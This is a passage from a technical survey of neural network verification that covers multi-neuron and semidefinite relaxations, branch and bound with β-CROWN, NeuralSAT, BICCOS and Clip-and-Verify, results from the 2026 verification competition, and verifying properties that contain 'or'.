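The first follows from setting x1 to 1, its largest value. Then x4 = max(0, x2), which lies on or below the straight line from 0 at x2 = −2 to 2 at x2 = 2. At the false point, this inequality allows x4 to be at most 0.5, while the triangle allows 1. Using it as the upper line for x4, and x3 ≥ z3 as the lower line for x3, backward substitution gives

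f ≥ (−0.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1) − (x2 + 2)/2 + 1 = 1 − 0.5x1,

which is at least 0.5. One line per neuron is enough to reach the exact minimum, provided that the upper line may depend on x1 and x2 separately.

A neuron with d inputs can have as many as ⌈d/2⌉ times "d choose ⌈d/2⌉" linear upper bounds. That is two bounds for two inputs, as in the example, but about 5 × 10^30 for 100 inputs. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues showed that a verifier never has to list them all. Given a point that the current relaxation allows, the verifier can find the upper bound that the point violates most, or establish that it violates none, in time proportional to d.

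A slightly slower but easy-to-follow version of the search first measures how far each input has moved from the end of its range that makes the neuron's sum smallest. At the false point, x1 has moved the whole way and x2 a quarter of the way. The search then sets every input to the end that makes the sum largest and resets them one at a time to the opposite end, beginning with the one that has moved least, until the sum becomes negative. In the example, the sum starts at 1 + 2 − 1 = 2. Resetting x2 to −2 lowers the sum to −2, so the search stops after one reset and returns the inequality based on x2, which is the one used above.

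Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verifiers on this search. FastC2V runs backward substitution with DeepPoly's lines, finds the point where the bound is lowest, replaces the upper lines that this point violates, and repeats the substitution. OptC2V adds the violated inequalities to the triangle linear program and solves it again, up to three times for each bound. The table shows how many of the first 1,000 test images each method verified and the average time per image. kPoly combines k-ReLU with DeepPoly. The last column counts the images on which an attack failed, so no sound method could verify more.

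| Network and change per pixel | DeepPoly | FastC2V | Triangle linear program | OptC2V | kPoly | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 layers of 100, 0.026 | 160 (0.7 s) | 279 (9 s) | 201 (51 s) | 429 (137 s) | 441 | 842 |
| MNIST, 9 layers of 200, 0.015 | 259 (6 s) | 392 (57 s) | 307 (2,825 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 506 | 911 |
| MNIST, convolutional, trained for verification, 0.3 | 652 (7 s) | 691 (16 s) | 743 (25 s) | 771 (102 s) | 736 | 831 |
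| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 2/255 | 359 (3 s) | 390 (15 s) | 373 (38 s) | 398 (105 s) | 399 | 482 |

On three of these four networks, FastC2V beat the linear program that marks the convex relaxation barrier, in a fraction of the time. OptC2V and kPoly were about equally strong. kPoly links neurons in the same layer, while OptC2V links a neuron to the layer before it, so a verifier could use both. On the first network, about half of the images on which the attack failed still remained unverified.

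Later work handled the relaxation's exponentially many inequalities by solving the dual problem, where each inequality has a nonnegative multiplier. Any choice of these multipliers gives a valid bound, so a solver can leave nearly all of them at zero and work on a small active set. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Active Sets* (De Palma, Behl and colleagues, 2021) uses this approach to compute bounds from the tighter relaxation without a general linear programming solver.

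### Semidefinite relaxations

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang proposed another way of linking neurons in 2018. A ReLU with input z and output y satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y² = yz,

and these three conditions describe it exactly, because the last one forces y to be either 0 or z. Only the products y² and yz are not linear. A semidefinite relaxation treats every product of two values in the network as a new variable, which makes the conditions linear, and arranges these variables in a matrix. It then requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, which means that the square of any linear combination of the values must come out as at least 0.

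In the example network, consider the edge of the rectangle where x1 = 1, so that z4 = x2. The square of x4 − x2/2 − 1 must be at least 0. Expanding it gives

x4² − x4x2 + x2²/4 + 1 − 2x4 + x2 ≥ 0.

The first two terms cancel because x4² = x4z4 = x4x2, and x2² is at most 4. This leaves x4 ≤ (x2 + 2)/2, the same inequality that Tjandraatmadja and colleagues' method derives differently. At (1, −1) it again limits x4 to 0.5.

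The matrix has a row and a column for every neuron it covers, so covering all the neurons in a 10,000-neuron network takes 100 million entries. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* describes these methods as tighter but less efficient. Singh, Ganvir and colleagues found that the 2018 version did not scale to their larger networks, which had up to 100,000 neurons.

### Joint bounds for two or three chosen neurons

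k-ReLU and PRIMA compute joint constraints throughout the network. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute them for only two or three neurons at a time. They added this method, called PMNR, to Marabou, a verifier that combines bounds with case splitting.

PMNR starts with DeepPoly's bounds and scores every unstable neuron, using a rule adapted from those that verifiers use to choose which neuron to split. The score estimates how wide the output's range would be if the neuron were restricted to each of its cases. PMNR then selects the highest-scoring neurons from the layer with the highest total score.

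PMNR forms linear combinations of these neurons with coefficients of −1, 0 or 1, at least two of them nonzero. There are four such combinations for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four, which is why Shmuel and Katz stop at three. PMNR bounds each combination in every on/off case of the chosen neurons and keeps the loosest bound, which is valid in all cases. It then uses linear programs to tighten the ranges of the other neurons, and repeats the process up to ten times. In a small worked example, DeepPoly's lower bound on the output was −0.15. Eight joint constraints on two neurons raised it to 0.1, which proved the property without splitting.

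The experiments used 344 robustness problems on six MNIST networks with 280 to 800 hidden neurons. Marabou computed its first bounds with DeepPoly alone, with PMNR, or with joint constraints for nearly all neurons. Every version then used DeepPoly and case splitting, with a limit of 14,100 seconds per problem.

| Networks | Problems | Solved with DeepPoly | Solved with PMNR | Solved with nearly all neurons |
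|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 8 layers of 100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| Other piecewise linear networks | 172 | 141 | 147 | 40 |
| ReLU with products and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| Leaky ReLU with sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |
| Total | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

Two thirds of PMNR's advantage over DeepPoly comes from a single network. Using constraints for nearly all neurons usually took too long, but it solved every problem on the network with products and softmax, where PMNR missed seven. On many easy problems, PMNR only added time. Shmuel and Katz did not compare PMNR with PRIMA or k-ReLU, and the version with nearly all neurons is their own, so the results don't show whether choosing a few neurons beats the best earlier method.

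### Limits that depend on the function, the network or the region

A bound can be loose because of the function a network computes, or only because of how its neurons compute it. Baader and colleagues separate these causes in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*. They call a relaxation precise for a network if it gives the exact minimum and maximum on every box of inputs, and ask which piecewise linear functions can be computed by at least one network for which the relaxation is precise.

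Any function of one input that only rises or only falls can be computed by some network that interval arithmetic analyzes precisely. The same is true of every convex function with DeepPoly's lines or the triangle, and of every piecewise linear function with a joint relaxation of one layer. With two inputs, the triangle is imprecise for every network that computes the larger of x and y, as the previous section described. The proof takes a box around a point where x = y, small enough that each ReLU in the network either never switches inside it or switches exactly along the line x = y. On this box, the triangle relaxation of the whole network is no tighter than that of y + ReLU(x − y), which overestimates the maximum.

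Relating the ReLU to both inputs removes this limit. For x and y between 0 and 1, this gives the bound ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y, so y + ReLU(x − y) is at most 1, the true maximum. In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) extend this to the largest of any number of inputs by comparing them one after another.

They also prove that joint relaxations have a barrier of their own, even if the verifier computes the full hull of every layer. A network with one input x between −1 and 1 shows why. Its first layer computes u = ReLU(x + 1) and v = ReLU(x), and later layers compute

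f = |u − 1| + |v − 0.5|,

using two ReLUs for each absolute value. As x rises, the point (u, v) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 1), and f never falls below 0.5. But (1, 0.5) is halfway between (0, 0) and (2, 1), so the first layer's hull contains it, and f = 0 there. Constraints on later layers cannot exclude this point, because they must accept everything that the first layer's relaxation allows. Multiplying f by a large constant makes the error as large as desired.

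A hull that spans several layers at once would solve this example. Mao and colleagues prevent this by separating the two parts of the network with layers that only copy their inputs, adding enough of them that no hull reaches from one part to the other. This works against hulls that span any fixed fraction of the layers below 100%. A hull of the entire network is always exact, but computing it is as hard as the original problem. The theorem also covers sigmoid and tanh. Mao and colleagues have formalised all their proofs in Lean.

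Unlike the result about the larger of two inputs, this barrier applies to particular networks, and rewriting the network can remove it. If the true minimum and maximum of an output y on the region are m and M, the network can end with

m + ReLU(y − m) − ReLU(y − M),

which equals y for every value that occurs. The inputs to the two ReLUs always differ by M − m, so a joint relaxation keeps the difference between their outputs from 0 to M − m, and the final bounds are exact. The construction is useless for verification because it requires m and M in advance.

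Mao and colleagues write that no single-neuron relaxation can achieve this. That is true if one network must be precise on every box, as in Baader and colleagues' definition, but their own theorem fixes the region first. For a fixed region, placing the two ReLUs in sequence makes even interval arithmetic exact:

M − ReLU(M − m − ReLU(y − m)).

The inner ReLU is never negative, so the outer one stays between 0 and M − m regardless of the range the verifier has computed for y. Joint relaxations are therefore better for networks that must be precise on many regions.

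Dividing the input region removes the barrier without changing the network. Once every neuron is stable on each piece, the triangle relaxation is exact. Mao and colleagues prove that full-layer hulls never need more pieces than the triangle relaxation in the worst case, and sometimes need far fewer. For a network that finds the largest of 20 inputs by successive comparisons, splitting with single-neuron relaxations takes 2^19 = 524,288 pieces to find the exact minimum and maximum, while joint relaxations need only one. Proving f ≥ 0 may take far fewer pieces than finding these exact bounds.

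## Since 2018: splitting only where the bound falls short

Suppose the property for the example network is x5 ≤ −0.25 instead of x5 ≤ 0, so f must be at least 0.25 on the whole rectangle. This stricter property is true, but the best lower bound on f from relaxing each neuron separately is 0. The verifier can prove the property by splitting one neuron and computing a new bound for each case.

Take x4. If it is off, f = x3 + 1, and the lower line x3 ≥ 0 gives a bound of 1. If it is on, it equals x1 + x2 − 1, and the lower line with slope 1 for x3 gives

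f ≥ (−0.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1) − (x1 + x2 − 1) + 1 = 3 − 1.5x1 − 0.5x2,

which is at least 0.5 on the rectangle. Both bounds are above 0.25, so one split proves the property. The exact analysis had to consider all four on/off combinations, whereas here x3 stays relaxed and two cases are enough.

### Branch and bound

This procedure is branch and bound, which Bunel and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2018. The verifier keeps a list of open subproblems, which at first contains only the original problem. It removes one subproblem and computes lb. If lb is at least 0, the verifier discards the subproblem. Otherwise it splits the subproblem into two that together cover the same inputs, and adds both to the list. If the list becomes empty, the property holds, because every input belongs to some discarded subproblem. The verifier reports a violation if it finds an input with f(x) < 0, and "unknown"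 if time runs out first.

Splitting a neuron makes it linear in each case, so it no longer adds any error. Each case also covers fewer inputs, which can narrow the ranges of other neurons. Once the verifier has split every unstable neuron, no relaxation remains, so the method is complete. The worst case is still 2^n subproblems for n unstable neurons.

Planet and Reluplex also split neurons, but they needed a linear programming solver for each subproblem. Later verifiers use backward substitution, which can bound many subproblems at once on a GPU. On the aircraft networks, Reluplex made 1.5 million splits in 110 hours while proving one property, or about four per second. α,β-CROWN, in the baseline run that Zhou and colleagues used to test Clip-and-Verify, went through 7.2 million subproblems on the aircraft networks in 281 seconds, or about 25,000 per second. The hardware and the mix of properties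 were different, but splitting has clearly become much faster.

### Splitting the input region instead

A verifier can also split the input region instead of a neuron. In the example, halving the rectangle at x2 = 0 works as well as splitting x4. In the lower half, x4 is always off and f is at least 1. In the upper half, x3 is always on and the input to x4 lies between −2 and 2, so the upper line for x4 is (x1 + x2 + 1)/2. This gives f ≥ 1.5 − x1, which is at least 0.5.

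Halving the rectangle at x1 = 0 works less well. The best bound is 0.8 for the left half but only 0.2 for the right half, which the verifier would have to divide again.

Each part of a divided box is a smaller box, so the verifier can bound it with the usual procedure, whatever activation functions the network uses. But the number of parts doubles with each input halved, so halving every input once gives 32 parts for an aircraft network with five inputs and 2^3072 for a CIFAR-10 photograph, which has 3,072 colour values. Verifiers therefore tend to split inputs when the network has few inputs, and neurons when it has many inputs. Duong and colleagues do this in NeuralSAT, and Ladner and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in PyRAT.

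### β-CROWN: using the split in the bound

Splitting a neuron leaves a region that is usually not a box. If x3 is off, then x2 ≤ x1 − 2, and only a small triangle at the corner (1, −2) of the rectangle remains. But backward substitution ends by minimising a linear function over the whole box. With x3 off, f = 1 − x4, and the upper line for x4 gives

f ≥ −(x1 + x2)/3.

This function's minimum over the rectangle is −1, at (1, 2), which is worse than the bound of 0 before the split. But x3 is on at (1, 2), so that corner is not part of this case.

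β-CROWN, published in 2021, corrects this with a multiplier β for each split neuron. The input z3 is at most 0 when x3 is off, so for any β ≥ 0, adding βz3 cannot raise the right-hand side:

f ≥ −(x1 + x2)/3 + β(−0.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1).

With β = 2/3, the x2 terms cancel and the bound becomes (2/3)(1 − x1), which is never negative on the rectangle. This raises lb from −1 to 0 without a linear programming solver. For a neuron that is on, the verifier subtracts βz instead, because z is then at least 0.

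In a deeper network, backward substitution adds β to the split neuron's coefficient or subtracts it, then continues towards the input. Every nonnegative β gives a valid bound, so gradient ascent can adjust the β multipliers together with the slopes of α-CROWN. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general formula that allows further linear constraints and reduces to β-CROWN without them.

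### Which neuron to split

x3 is a poor choice in the example. When it is on, the best multiplier is 1/3, and the bound is again (2/3)(1 − x1), with a minimum of 0. The verifier has gained nothing in this case and must split x4 as well. Splitting x4 first would have finished the proof in two cases.

Filtered smart branching is a common rule for choosing which neuron to split. NeuralSAT uses it, as do the experiments with BICCOS, described below. The rule quickly estimates the bounds that would result from splitting each candidate and prefers the neurons whose splits improve them most. With CROWN's default slope and no multipliers, splitting x4 gives a bound of 0.5 in both cases, while splitting x3 gives −1/6 and −1, so even this rough estimate is enough to pick x4, the right neuron.

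The rule is based only on the effect of the next split, so it can still lead to a bad choice. A bad choice near the start can waste a lot of computation because the verifier may have to repeat almost the same work in both branches.

### NeuralSAT: remembering failed combinations

Ordinary branch and bound discards each subproblem once it is proved and doesn't use that proof to help with the others. Duong and colleagues' verifier, NeuralSAT, instead uses a SAT solver that learns clauses, as Planet did, and checks each combination of on/off settings with linear programming and linear bounds.

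Duong and colleagues illustrate this with a proof of the original property, x5 ≤ 0, in four iterations:

1. With no neuron decided, NeuralSAT computes x5 ≤ 1, which leaves room for a violation. It sets x4 to off.
2. With x4 off, it computes x5 ≤ −1. No violation is possible here, so it adds the clause "x4 is on" and undoes its choice.
3. The new clause forces x4 on. The bounds are now x3 ≥ 0.5 and x5 ≤ 0.5, so a violation still seems possible, but x3 must also be on.
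4. With both neurons on, the linear program finds no input with x5 > 0. NeuralSAT never chose these settings freely, so it has no choice left to undo and reports "unsat".

The bounds on x5 in this illustration come from interval arithmetic. In the third iteration, for instance, x3 ≥ 0.5 and x4 ≤ 2 give x5 ≤ −0.5 + 2 − 1 = 0.5. Backward substitution would have given x5 ≤ −0.5 there and ended the proof one iteration earlier. With the best slope for x3, α-CROWN proves the property without any splits.

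On larger networks, one clause can save work in many parts of the search. If NeuralSAT has learned that neurons 2 and 3 cannot both be off in a violation, then whenever it turns neuron 2 off, it also turns neuron 3 on. The solver can also trace a contradiction back to the choices that caused it and undo several choices at once.

NeuralSAT also restarts. After 300 subproblems or 50 seconds, it drops all its choices and tries neurons in a different order, but keeps the clauses, so it can recover from a bad first choice. Duong and colleagues tested restarts on 60 hard robustness problems, having removed those that α,β-CROWN and another verifier, MN-BaB, could solve within 20 seconds. Allowing up to three restarts raised the number of proofs from 38 to 58. Both runs used clause learning, so the increase measures the effect of restarting with saved clauses, not of clause learning alone. α,β-CROWN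 proved all 60 without learning clauses.

Duong and colleagues report an average clause length of 16 for their largest network, which has 62,464 neurons. They point out that a clause of this length can rule out 2^62448 combinations. That is one in 65,536 of all combinations, and the search might never have reached most of those ruled out.

### Cutting planes

A clause takes effect only when the solver has set all but one of its neurons. A cutting plane, or cut, is a linear inequality that can tighten the bound earlier by removing some of the impossible values a relaxation allows. Cuts for neural networks often use the mixed-integer formulation's variable a, which is 1 when a neuron is on and 0 when it is off. For a relaxed neuron, a can take any value between 0 and 1, and the cut limits these fractional values too.

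GCP-CROWN (2022) includes arbitrary cuts in backward substitution by giving each a multiplier, much as β-CROWN does for splits. It gets the cuts from a mixed-integer solver. They are strong, but on large networks the solver may run out of time before producing any.

BICCOS, the method of Zhou and colleagues, takes its cuts from subproblems that branch and bound has already proved. If the verifier has proved the case where neurons 1 and 3 are both off, a violation needs at least one of them to be on, so

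a1 + a3 ≥ 1.

In general, the cut adds up a over the neurons that were on in the proved case, subtracts the sum of a over those that were off, and requires the result to be at most one less than the number that were on. The cut may exclude inputs that put the neurons in exactly these states, but the verifier has already proved the property for them.

Cuts in this raw form are of little use within the same search tree. If the tree first split neuron 1, every subproblem in the other branch has neuron 1 on, and a1 + a3 ≥ 1 already holds there. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten each cut. It drops splits that had a multiplier of zero and did little to improve the bound, then checks whether it can still prove the case with the remaining splits.

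In the example network, suppose a verifier splits x3 first and then proves the case with x3 on and x4 off. The raw cut is a3 ≤ a4, which adds no constraint when x3 is off. But x4 being off is enough to prove f ≥ 1, whether x3 is on or off, so the cut can be shortened to a4 ≥ 1. The shortened cut also eliminates the branch where x3 is off, because x4 cannot be on there.

To find cuts with few variables early, BICCOS also grows several shallow trees with different first splits before the main search, and it explores subproblems with few splits before those with many.

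Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on a CIFAR-10 network that is hard for other verifiers. β-CROWN proved robustness for 47.5% of the test images and GCP-CROWN for 49.0%, out of at most 65.0% that could be robust. BICCOS reached 52.0% with shortened cuts from proved subproblems, 52.5% with the extra trees, and 54.5% in its full version, which can also use cuts from a mixed-integer solver. On the much larger networks for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, two collections of photographs with 100 and 200 classes, GCP-CROWN did no better than β-CROWN, while BICCOS proved five or six more properties in each set of 200 problems.

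### Clip-and-Verify: shrinking the region and the ranges

β-CROWN takes splits into account when it bounds f, but in practice it leaves the pre-activation bounds of the other neurons at the values computed before the search. Recomputing them for each subproblem would be too slow. For one network with three hidden layers, Zhou and colleagues estimate about 10 seconds per subproblem. Clip-and-Verify updates the ranges with linear functions that the verifier has already computed, which takes about 0.3 seconds in the same example.

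When a verifier splits the input region, it can reuse the linear bound on f. α-CROWN's best bound for the example network is

f ≥ (2/3)(1 − x1).

This bound is too low to prove f ≥ 0.25 on the whole rectangle, but it is high enough wherever x1 is at most 0.625. The verifier therefore splits the rectangle at x1 = 0.625, and only the strip with x1 between 0.625 and 1 still needs a proof. On that strip, the input to x4 is at least −2.375, compared with −4 on the whole rectangle, so the upper line for x4 is closer to the ReLU. The best bound on the strip is 13/35, or about 0.37, which completes the proof.

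Neuron splits also shrink the input region. If x3 is off, then x2 ≤ x1 − 2. The smallest box containing these inputs has x1 between 0 and 1 and x2 between −2 and −1. The input to x4 is at most −1 in this box, so x4 is off and f = 1. The multiplier in β-CROWN raised the bound for this case only to 0, because the range of x4 stayed the same.

Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping, because the new box may include inputs that the constraint rules out. Complete clipping is more precise and uses the constraints directly to tighten the ranges of selected neurons, with one multiplier per constraint. For a single constraint, the bound is a piecewise linear function of the multiplier and has one peak, so the program can find the best value exactly by sorting the points where the slope changes. With several constraints, the program adjusts one multiplier at a time. This took 0.0028 seconds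 per round on a GPU, compared with 2.47 seconds for the solver Gurobi limited to ten iterations, and the bounds were about equally accurate.

The table shows the effect on three benchmarks where α,β-CROWN splits the input region. The number of properties proved barely changed.

| Benchmark | Subproblems without clipping | With relaxed clipping | With complete clipping | Total time (none / relaxed / complete) |
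|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of neural network controllers | 142.3 million | 66.4 million | 5.3 million | 115 s / 98 s / 84 s |
| Aircraft networks | 7.2 million | 2.6 million | 1.5 million | 281 s / 150 s / 169 s |
| Networks for databases and video streaming | 4.4 million | 2.3 million | 2.1 million | 1,581 s / 1,166 s / 2,846 s |

Complete clipping removed 96% of the subproblems for the controllers but only 27% of the running time. In the last row, it halved the number of subproblems but took 80% longer than no clipping. Complete clipping helped most on very long searches. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN had not proved one simulated quadrotor stable after three days. Relaxed clipping finished in 58 hours, and complete clipping finished in 22 hours after 1.1 billion subproblems. For a larger region, only complete clipping finished, in 29 hours.

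Clip-and-Verify also works with neuron splitting and can be combined with BICCOS. The next table shows how many properties each of the four methods proved on image classifiers, using the same hardware.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | BICCOS | Clipping with β-CROWN | Clipping with BICCOS | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional networks | 20 | 25 | 22 | 27 | 29 |
| CIFAR-10, residual networks | 60 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
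| CIFAR-100 | 119 | 121 | 126 | 131 | 168 |
| TinyImageNet | 135 | 138 | 140 | 144 | 157 |

BICCOS gains less over β-CROWN here than in its own paper, where it proved 125 properties on CIFAR-100 and 140 on TinyImageNet. β-CROWN proved 119 and 135 in both papers, so gains of a few properties seem to depend on settings or hardware as well as on the method. Even the best combination leaves 37 properties on CIFAR-100 undecided.

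### With and without splitting in 2026

The 2026 competition gives a broader view of how much splitting adds. SuperSimple, the baseline that uses CROWN and α-CROWN but never splits, proved 544 properties in the main track, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. Bright, from the University of Kent, falls between the two in design. It combines DeepPoly, α-CROWN and β-CROWN bounds with branch and bound, and can pass some subproblems to a mixed-integer solver. The table gives Ladner and colleagues' counts of the properties each tool proved on 11 of the 24 benchmarks.

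| Benchmark | Problems | SuperSimple | Bright | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 186 | 54 | 133 | 139 |
| Sentence classifiers | 1,080 | 161 | 278 | 418 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 60 | 14 | 59 | 59 |
| Malware classifiers | 150 | 120 | 120 | 121 |
| Image classifiers with a short time limit | 180 | 21 | 23 | 25 |
| Networks with added unstable neurons | 120 | 28 | 58 | 96 |
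| Databases and video streaming | 194 | 26 | not entered | 194 |
| Power grid | 69 | 17 | not entered | 62 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 0 | 89 | 127 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 0 | 104 | 139 |
| Hard problems from certified training | 60 | 0 | not entered | 27 |

Splitting helped much more on some networks than on others. It added one proof for the malware classifiers and four for the image classifiers with a short time limit, but on the taxiing controller, which has only four inputs, it raised the number of proofs from 14 to 59. Bounds can be loose even on small networks. The sentence classifiers have one hidden layer of 128 neurons, yet SuperSimple proved less than 40% as many properties as the winner.

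The benchmark with added unstable neurons directly tests the weakness of linear bounds. It consists of existing problems, with some of the networks rewritten to compute the same function with fewer stable neurons. The rewriting does not change the true minimum of f, but the relaxation has to approximate more neurons.

Several differences besides splitting affect the comparison with SuperSimple. SuperSimple ran on a machine with 64 virtual processors and no GPU, while Bright and α,β-CROWN used a GPU. The machines cost about the same, but a GPU is much faster at backward substitution on large networks, so SuperSimple may have run out of time on problems that its bound was tight enough to prove. α,β-CROWN also uses cuts, clipping and, for small networks, a mixed-integer solver.

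SuperSimple also has no results for eight of the 24 benchmarks, which account for 375 of the winner's proofs. On the other 16, SuperSimple has 544 proofs, about a third as many as the winner's 1,607.

The designers of the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks removed the problems that plain CROWN could prove, so SuperSimple's zeros there do not mean that linear bounds fail on such networks in general. Kaulen chose the certified-training problems by how long α,β-CROWN ran on them. For each of six image classifiers, he took two problems solved within 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000, and three still unsolved after 1,000. Without these three benchmarks, SuperSimple's count is about 41% of the winner's.

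Bright's results help separate the effect of plain branch and bound from that of the later refinements. On the nine benchmarks with results for all three tools, SuperSimple proved 429 properties, Bright 914 and α,β-CROWN 1,174. Bright therefore proved 485 more than SuperSimple, which is most of α,β-CROWN's lead of 745, although part of Bright's gain must come from its GPU.

### The ranking

The competition gives the best tool on each benchmark 100 points and the others a proportional share, so a benchmark with 12 problems counts as much as one with 1,080. α,β-CROWN won the main track with 2,344.0 points, ahead of Vibecheck with 2,278.6, PyRAT with 1,813.6 and NeuralSAT with 1,725.5. NeuralSAT proved 1,639 properties to PyRAT's 1,586 but lost points for incorrect answers. Bright came seventh with 1,000.5 points, and SuperSimple came ninth of 13 with 665.3, ahead of four tools that all do more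 than compute a single bound.

α,β-CROWN had also won in 2025. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, placed NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third that year. The two competition reports list the same version of NeuralSAT's code, so its drop to fourth place probably reflects changes in the other entrants and the benchmarks. PyRAT, for example, moved from a machine without a GPU to one with a GPU.

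Vibecheck was new in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines linear bounds, zonotopes, optimised slopes and a mixed-integer solver with branch and bound on a GPU. It proved 1,947 properties in the main track, 35 fewer than α,β-CROWN, whose developers have worked on this line of research since CROWN appeared in 2018.

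## Output properties that contain "or"

Linear bounds remove the "or" between a ReLU's on and off cases. An output property can also contain an "or", and bounding each of its conditions separately may then fail no matter how tight the bounds are.

One of the competition's benchmarks uses a small version of YOLO, a network that finds objects in photographs. It divides the image into 13 × 13 cells and proposes five bounding boxes per cell, 845 in all. Ladner and colleagues describe the property as requiring that, after any allowed change to the image, at least one box still predicts the same object with a confidence above a set threshold. The box that meets this requirement may differ from image to image.

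### Why robustness needs only separate bounds

Nine separate bounds are enough to prove that a digit classifier is robust, because the property joins the nine margins with "and". Its negation joins them with "or", so a violation exists if any of the nine margins is negative somewhere. A solver can search for a violation of each margin separately, and the property holds if all nine searches find nothing.

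Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022), in *Vehicle*, do this for a network that steers a car in a crosswind. Their tool, Vehicle, translates readable specifications into queries for a verifier. To prove that the car stays on the road, they need the network's output N to satisfy

|N(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25

for all sensor readings x and y between −3.25 and 3.25. The absolute value stands for two inequalities joined by "and", so there are two ways to violate it. Vehicle writes one query for each, and the property holds only if the verifier Marabou can satisfy neither.

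An "or" in the property itself does not separate like this, because "at every input, A or B holds" can be true even if A fails at some inputs and B fails at others.

### Proving an "or" with a weighted average

Take one input x between −1 and 1, with two objectives

f1 = x and f2 = −x.

At every x, at least one of the two outputs is at least 0. But each output has a minimum of −1, so even exact lower bounds on the individual outputs don't prove the "or".

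The average of the two functions is (x − x)/2 = 0 at every x. Two negative numbers cannot have an average of 0, so one of the functions is always at least 0. More generally, for any weight λ between 0 and 1,

max(f1, f2) ≥ λf1 + (1 − λ)f2.

A lower bound of at least 0 on the right-hand side proves the "or". The verifier must combine the functions before bounding them, because averaging the two separately computed bounds would give −1 again.

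Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, use this idea to check whether the same change can make a network misclassify both of two images. The property holds if every allowed change leaves at least one image's margin at 0 or above. It can hold even when neither image is robust on its own, because different changes may be needed to make the network misclassify each one.

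Their verifier, RACoon, computes a linear lower bound on each margin as a function of the change. It then solves a small linear program to find the lowest value that the larger of the two bounds can take. Banerjee and Singh prove that this value is at least 0 exactly when, for every allowed change, at least one of the bounds is at least 0. The variables in the dual program are weights on the two bounds, and RACoon optimises them together with the slopes of the ReLUs' lower lines.

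### When no single weighting works

The linear program is exact for two linear functions, but the network's real outputs are not linear. Keep the same range for x and take

f1 = 1 − 4ReLU(x) and f2 = 1 − 4ReLU(−x).

The function f1 equals 1 when x ≤ 0, and f2 equals 1 when x ≥ 0. Neither function exceeds 1, so the larger of the two is always 1. This resembles an object moving across an image, where the first "box" detects it when x is at most 0.25 and the second when x is at least −0.25.

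The weighted average is 1 − 4λ at x = 1 and 4λ − 3 at x = −1. The first value is at least 0 only if λ is at most 1/4, and the second only if λ is at least 3/4, so no λ satisfies both. The best choice, λ = 1/2, gives a bound of −1, even though the "or" holds by a clear margin. Tighter relaxations of the ReLUs cannot help, because the exact average for this λ is −1 at both ends.

Splitting the region at x = 0 solves the problem. The verifier puts all the weight on f2 in the right half, because f2 = 1 there, and all the weight on f1 in the left half, where f1 = 1. Each half needs only one bound, but the objectives differ.

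### Building the "or" into the network

A verifier that accepts only one objective can still handle these properties if extra layers combine the conditions. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) turns each "or" into a maximum and each "and" into a minimum, which reduces any combination of linear inequalities to the sign of one output. The same verification procedure then applies to all of them. Bunel and colleagues note that this does not make the problem easier to solve.

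A maximum needs only one ReLU:

max(f1, f2) = f2 + ReLU(f1 − f2).

This turns the property's "or" into an on/off case like those inside the network, and a linear bound can cover it. Replacing the new ReLU with its lower line, of slope α, gives

f2 + α(f1 − f2) = αf1 + (1 − α)f2.

The slope is therefore the weight from the previous examples. When α-CROWN optimises the slope of the appended ReLU, it searches for a good weighting without treating the "or" specially. For f1 = x and f2 = −x, CROWN's default slope of 1 gives a bound of −1, while the optimised slope of 1/2 gives 0.

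The second pair still needs a split. Splitting the appended ReLU divides the region at x = 0, but the bound stays at −1 unless the verifier also updates the ranges of the other two ReLUs. With the new ranges, each half has a bound of 1.

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, use a different construction. Their example asks whether output y2 can exceed y1 or y3. They add

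t1 = ReLU(y2 − y1), t2 = ReLU(y2 − y3) and z = t1 + t2.

The sum z is positive exactly when at least one of the two comparisons is true. The "or" describes the violation, so the property is an "and" requiring that y2 exceed neither y1 nor y3. The construction adds few neurons compared with the rest of the network, and Elboher and colleagues need the single output for their method of merging neurons. For a verifier based on linear bounds, it has no advantage over bounding y1 − y2 and y3 − y2 separately. The objective would be −z, which never exceeds 0, so proving the property means showing that both new ReLUs are always off.

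Combining an "and" into one output can even make the bound worse. Suppose two margins are x1 + 1 and x2 + 1, with both inputs between −1 and 1. Separately, each has a lower bound of 0, which proves the "and". Their minimum is

(x2 + 1) − ReLU(x2 − x1).

The ReLU's upper line is (x2 − x1)/2 + 1, so the bound on the minimum is (x1 + x2)/2, which can be as low as −1. It is therefore better to keep the parts of an "and" separate and combine only the parts of an "or".

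### One problem per clause, or one model for all

DNNV, which Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021) introduced in *DNNV*, follows this division. It negates the property and rewrites the result as an "or" of clauses, each an "and" of linear inequalities. Each clause describes one kind of violation and becomes a separate verification problem. The original property holds if every kind of violation is proved impossible.

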